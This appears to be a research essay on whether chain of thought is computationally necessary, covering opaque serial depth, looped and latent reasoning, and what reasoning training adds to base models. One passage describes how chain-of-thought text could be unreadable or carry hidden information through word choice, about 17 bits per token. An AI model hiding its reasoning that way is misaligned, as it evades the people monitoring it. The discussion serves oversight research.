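Some problems should leave a model no choice, because a standard transformer can return a result to its first layer only by writing it down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that it can carry out between one readable token and the next. The definition allows for rearranging the computation to make the chain as short as possible. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and a text of T tokens, they calculated an upper bound of

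$$11{,}322+20\log_2 T$$

At the maximum text length, this comes to 11,662 operations. Doubling the text length adds only 20. If a problem can't be solved without a longer chain of dependent operations, some intermediate results have to go through the text.

However, the bound allows thousands of basic operations, enough for far more than the two or three lookups that models have performed. A better-trained model of the same size might therefore do much more without writing out its steps.

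The argument also applies only to inherently serial problems, and few benchmark problems have been proven to be inherently serial. Transformers can learn shortcuts for tasks that look serial because people do them one step at a time, as they did for finite-state automata. The limits from complexity theory concern growing inputs, so they don't show that a particular competition problem needs 50 written steps. Opus 4.5 solved many competition problems without writing any steps.

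The text may hold the necessary state without revealing what the model is doing with it. Zhu and colleagues removed every word from their model's chains of thought and kept only the numbers and symbols. The result was unreadable, but a model trained on it multiplied at least as well as before. A model could also store information in its choice of words. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry almost 17 bits, enough for a five-digit number, even if the sentence around it is about something else. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that written tokens are readable, and suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text alone.

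### Looping instead of writing

The argument fails for looped transformers, which can return a result to an earlier layer without writing it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved what a transformer can solve on an input of n tokens when looping adds depth and filler adds width. With about (log n)^d repetitions of its layers and enough filler, it can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, whose circuits have a depth proportional to (log n)^d. With d = 1, this includes deciding whether two points in a network are connected. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so the number of repetitions can stay small. Looped transformers have shown gains on longer copying, parity and addition problems, but these were measured in small networks that each learned one task.

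In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds the vector from its final layer back in as the next input, in place of a token. If people can't read these vectors, the hidden computation can grow with each one. A 50-layer network that produces 1,000 such vectors could pass a result through 50,000 layers before it writes a word.

Zhu and colleagues tried a simple version, in which one vector replaces the digits of each intermediate result. They trained the model using the correct value for each vector. Accuracy on multiplication was almost the same as with written digits, and slightly higher for two five-digit numbers. On a problem that asks for the best path through a 4 × 5 grid of numbers, accuracy fell by 9 percent. The benefit was therefore mainly shorter reasoning. When they merged two neighbouring results into one vector, the model still handled values of one or two digits but got almost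 all larger ones wrong. Each vector then had to cover up to three operations instead of one, which was apparently more than the model could do in a single pass.

### Problems that nobody posed as programs

The fifth test for a general computer is whether the model uses it on ordinary problems. The experiments that edited written values show that text can serve as working memory, which a general computer would need. But the multiplication model had been trained on a fixed procedure, and the lookup prompts included instructions to write down each intermediate result, so both tasks were already close to program execution. The mathematics problems in *Thought Anchors* are closer to ordinary problems, but its evidence is 20 solutions by one model.

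An interpreter needs instructions as well as memory. Even a network that can only multiply needs memory to store its carries, so memory alone doesn't make a network an interpreter. The planning sentences that Bogdan and colleagues identified may serve as instructions, because replacing one can lead the model to do a different calculation. But a plan might also just remind the model of a familiar method.

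Editing the plan would distinguish these possibilities. In the problem about 66666, researchers could replace the decision to convert to decimal with an unfamiliar procedure that has a known result, and see whether the model carries it out. They would then have to check whether the model uses the same components to do this as it uses to run a rule table in the prompt. Nobody has located those components in a language model, so no model has yet passed the fifth test.

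## What reasoning training adds to the base model

Every reasoning model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If reasoning training builds an interpreter, researchers should look for it in the weights that this training changed. If reasoning training only makes better use of what the base model has, any interpreter must already be in the base model.

Developers train models to reason in two main ways. In distillation, a model imitates solutions that a stronger reasoning model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. GRPO, a common method, weights each attempt by

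$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where r is the attempt's reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, each of those gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

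### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to raise base models to the level of reasoning models without changing their weights. They used nine pairs, each consisting of a base model and a reasoning model made from it, and followed these steps:

1. Sort the reasoning into categories. They averaged the reasoning model's internal vectors over each sentence it wrote and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each average using a few entries from a short list. The lists had 5 to 15 entries, and a language model named each one after reading sentences that activated it. The aim was to capture behaviours such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.
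2. Fit a vector for each category. They fed the reasoning model's text to the base model and found the places where the two models predicted different next tokens. They then fitted vectors that make the reasoning model's token more likely when added to the base model's internal vectors. A small extra network sets the strength.
3. Let the base model write. Wherever the two models disagree on the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the software adds that category's vector to the base model.
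4. Measure how much of the gap closes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{steered}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning}-\text{base}}$$

These are some of the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero models come from reinforcement learning alone, and QwQ from distillation followed by reinforcement learning:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base (%) | Steered (%) | Reasoning (%) | Recovery (%) | Tokens steered (%) |
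|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 | 23 |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, recovery averaged about 76 percent for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 percent for the four distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

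The category vectors matter. In tests on two of the pairs, recovery fell from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent when the researchers chose categories at random, and random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. The vectors are also too few to contain the answers to hundreds of problems.

The reasoning model runs alongside the base model throughout and determines where and in which direction to steer it, so the base model doesn't reach this level of reasoning alone. The base scores also look too low. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5 percent, slightly less than the 7-billion-parameter one. A larger model should do better, so part of the gap may come from how base models respond to the prompt rather than from what they can do.

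Reasoning training can improve a model's scores by adjusting very few parameters, which is another clue to what it adds. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total, and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent. The starting score may be too low, since another table in the paper gives it as 88 percent. Averaged over six mathematics tests, training the 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement that came from training all 7.6 billion weights. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, so it wasn't a base model.

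Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, just enough for the rule table of the universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, whose 30 entries take about 6 bits each. But the machine also needs a mechanism to read the table, and 208 bits leaves no room for one. Whatever improved the scores must already have been in the other weights.

### Two tokens

In October 2026, Wang, Dravid and colleagues got a similar effect without a second model (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*). They fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. The best opening for Olmo-3-7B was a period and two line breaks followed by "Okay", and for Qwen3-14B it was "Alright" and a comma. On MATH-500, these openings raised Olmo's accuracy from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Qwen's accuracy rose from 72 to 87 percent,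 also about the level of its trained counterpart.

The researchers found these openings by listing 20 that the base model was already likely to write, sampling 16 answers per problem with each, and picking the one whose answers agreed with each other most, which didn't require knowing the correct answers. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because some other openings produced answers twice as long and scored below the unaided model.

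Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. The probability of Qwen's opening rose from 0.04 to 0.58. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text.

"Okay" works because of Olmo's training data. Late in pretraining, developers often add a selected mixture of data in a stage called mid-training. Olmo's mixture contained synthetic reasoning traces, 83 percent of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the mixture and repeated the mid-training. With "Chicken" as the opening, accuracy rose from 2.4 percent to 37.2 percent, about the same as with "Okay".

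Olmo was trained extensively on reasoning before any reinforcement learning, so its base model is not a model of ordinary human text. The result shows that this ability was present before reinforcement learning, but not that it came from predicting ordinary text. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and suggest that differences in the models' reasoning data may explain this.

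### The choices that reinforcement learning changes

An opening recovers less of the gain in another October 2026 study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues). The study uses 120 AIME problems to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Both models read the text at every step. The base model samples the next token as usual unless the two models prefer different tokens, in which case the software inserts the trained model's choice.

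| Method | Correct on one attempt (%) | Share of gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0 |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 |
| "Alright", then the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.7 | 51 |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4 | 90.5 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100 |

The trained model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, but the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so it supplied roughly 250 per answer, which is a lot of help.

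Most of these tokens weren't obvious signs of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the replacements were ordinary words, and only about 2 percent were openings or pauses such as "Wait". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5 percent, so a simple rule doesn't reproduce whatever the trained model has learned about when to pause.

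The experiment can't show that the base model does all the computing. The trained model processes the whole text at each step, so it could work out something the base model can't and pass it on in one token. About 2 percent of the replacements, or five per answer, were numbers, and some of those may have been results of calculations.

### What repeated sampling can show

The best-known argument that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k attempts succeed with probability

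$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose training raises a model's chance on one problem from 1 to 60 percent and lowers its chance on another from 1 to 0.01 percent. Its average scores on the two problems are then:

| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 30% | 51% |

A model trained with reinforcement learning is far better than its base model in ordinary use, but the base model solves more problems when both get many attempts at each one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this across several families of models and tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more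 likely to find solutions it could already produce but doesn't enable it to solve new problems, whereas distillation can.

Lucky guesses are a problem for this argument. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt used sound reasoning. Programming tests, where guessing rarely works, showed the same reversal.

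Zhang and colleagues' two models also did about equally well at 256 attempts, where the base model solved 61.6 percent of problems and the trained one 61.4 percent. But the combination of the two solved 67.5 percent. The trained model's choices evidently help in ways that don't show up in its own repeated attempts, perhaps because those attempts are too similar.

Defenders of reinforcement learning use the same measure to point to problems that a base model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles for *RL Grokking Recipe* based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build small machines out of two kinds of parts to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The machines resemble finite-state automata or tag systems. In one family of puzzles, the machine must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts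 at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning stalled because no attempt earned a reward.

The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a machine passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 more updates the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply. The final model solved all the test puzzles. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another way to deal with the lack of rewards, in which a teacher model gives a little guidance on problems that are slightly too hard for the model being trained.

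However, zero successes don't prove that a model lacks the procedure. Suppose a solution takes 200 steps and the base model gets each step right 95 percent of the time. It will succeed about once in 28,500 attempts, so 1,024 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises the accuracy per step to 99.5 percent, 37 percent of attempts will succeed, even though the procedure is the same.

That improvement would still matter a great deal, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts computes unreliably. Pass@k can't show, at any number of attempts, whether a model has learned a new procedure or carries out an old one more reliably. To tell which, researchers have to examine the model's steps.

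### New combinations of old skills

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task where software can check every step. The task uses a made-up grammar with rules such as b → dff, which the model can apply in either direction. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on sequences in which each step applies one rule. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for shrinking a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. Shrinking the harder strings one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens.

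The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts such as this one:

```
rules       c → ae      a → bc
two steps   bae  →  bc  →  a
shortcut    bae  →  a
```

No such shortcut had appeared in pretraining, so reinforcement learning had produced new steps. But the shortcuts became common only if pretraining included chains of several shrinking steps in a row. Scattering the same number of shrinking steps through the data didn't have this effect.

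Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify step by step, each time using a valid shortcut. It also correctly applied one simplification that training had never shown or required in 7 of 9 circuits.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning does more than reorder complete solutions the base model already produces. But the 256-token limit created much of the difficulty, and the base model already had the rules for a slower solution. The new steps also resemble compiled code more than an interpreter, because each replaces a particular sequence of operations with a single operation.

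Other experiments test whether a model learns a general ability to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model what various functions do to a string of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter, then g(f(stop)) is "ppots". Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions taught the model to handle new pairs and longer chains. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's individual operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

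The training problems had to include combinations of functions. Yuan and colleagues report in a blog post about the work that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same with operations on lists, trees and other data structures. Training on single insertions and deletions did little to improve performance on sequences of them, whereas training on sequences improved both. This may explain why, in *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills usually couldn't solve problems that required two of those skills together.

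In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), most of the gain came from choosing between known methods. The researchers taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way at random. Working forward suits one kind of puzzle and working backward suits the other. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, models taught only one method levelled off at 50 to 60 percent, while those taught both learned which to use and reached at least 95 percent. The researchers saw no new methods appear.

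These findings conflict less than the slogans on either side suggest. Reinforcement learning can select methods, make them more reliable, and join or compress steps that the base model already takes. The size of each effect depends on the base model and on whether that effect is rewarded on the training problems.

### Reused, but not necessarily general

Reasoning training can reuse parts of the base model even if those parts don't form a general computer. A base model might have a few dozen narrow skills, such as heuristics for adding digits, a circuit for looking up names, and a habit of checking results. Reinforcement learning could teach it when to use each one. Steering vectors would then recover much of the gain from training, a suitable opening would put the model into its careful style, and practice would improve its use of several skills in a row. All the main results above could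 therefore occur in a model without an interpreter.

Learning to combine functions comes closer to what a computer does, because the model has to pass the result of one operation to the next. But Yuan and colleagues' model had learned each function in earlier training. An interpreter must also carry out new operations defined in the prompt, and follow loops and jumps. The Manufactoria result is further from interpretation than it may seem, because the model designs small machines but doesn't have to run them. All the puzzles in the family also require the same kind of machine, so one general design may solve them all.

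The results also aren't evidence against an interpreter. If a base model had one, reinforcement learning might just teach the model to use it more often. Showing this would require an experiment on the mechanism itself.

### The missing experiment

In such an experiment, researchers would first give a base model random rule tables to run and use activation patching to find the components that execute them. They would then disable those components and confirm that the model can no longer run new tables but can still recall facts and write fluent text. Finally, they would disable the same components in both the base model and the reasoning model made from it, and test both models on problems unrelated to rule tables, such as algebra or planning a journey.

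If reasoning runs on the interpreter, accuracy should fall on all of these problems, and most on those that need many dependent steps. If reasoning uses separate skills, most of that accuracy should remain. Controls would be as important as the main test, because almost everything a language model does involves copying and looking things up. Disabling the components that do this would damage reasoning even if the model had no interpreter. Researchers would need to compare the damage with the effect of disabling equally active components that play no part in running rule tables.

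*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads that several models use to draw conclusions from facts and rules in artificial problems. Disabling heads for three parts of this process at once almost eliminated the models' reasoning on those problems. It also reduced phi-4's accuracy on two other deduction tests to 35 and 41 percent, close to guessing.

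The paper also tests the models on MMLU, a multi-subject exam that is closer to the unrelated problems the experiment needs. Disabling the heads for one part of the process had little effect on Qwen3-8B or phi-4, no more than disabling random heads, but it did more harm to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. The paper's explanation is that other heads that read the context can compensate unless all three sets are disabled. This makes the result hard to interpret, because heads that read the context would help with an exam question even if the model didn't reason.

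*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) illustrates why controls matter. Disabling selected heads lowered a model's accuracy with written reasoning from 65.6 percent to zero, but disabling random heads also lowered it, to 37.5 percent. The selected heads also mattered when the model answered directly, so they weren't specific to written reasoning. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that removing heads that combine information harms reasoning sooner than removing heads that preserve it.

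*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to the first stage. It finds three types of attention heads that a model needs to infer an abstract rule from examples and apply it, but it tests the effect of disabling them only on that same task.

Post-training might also build components that a search of the base model would miss. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports specialised attention heads that appear during this training. When the researchers disabled some of them in Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning switched off, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30 to 36.6 percent. The test has 30 problems, so this is a difference of two, too few to show what the heads do.

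None of these studies starts from a mechanism that runs arbitrary programs. Olmo-3-7B would be a practical model in which to look for one, since its training data and intermediate checkpoints are public and it has a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Researchers would first have to check that it can run random rule tables well enough to make the search worthwhile.
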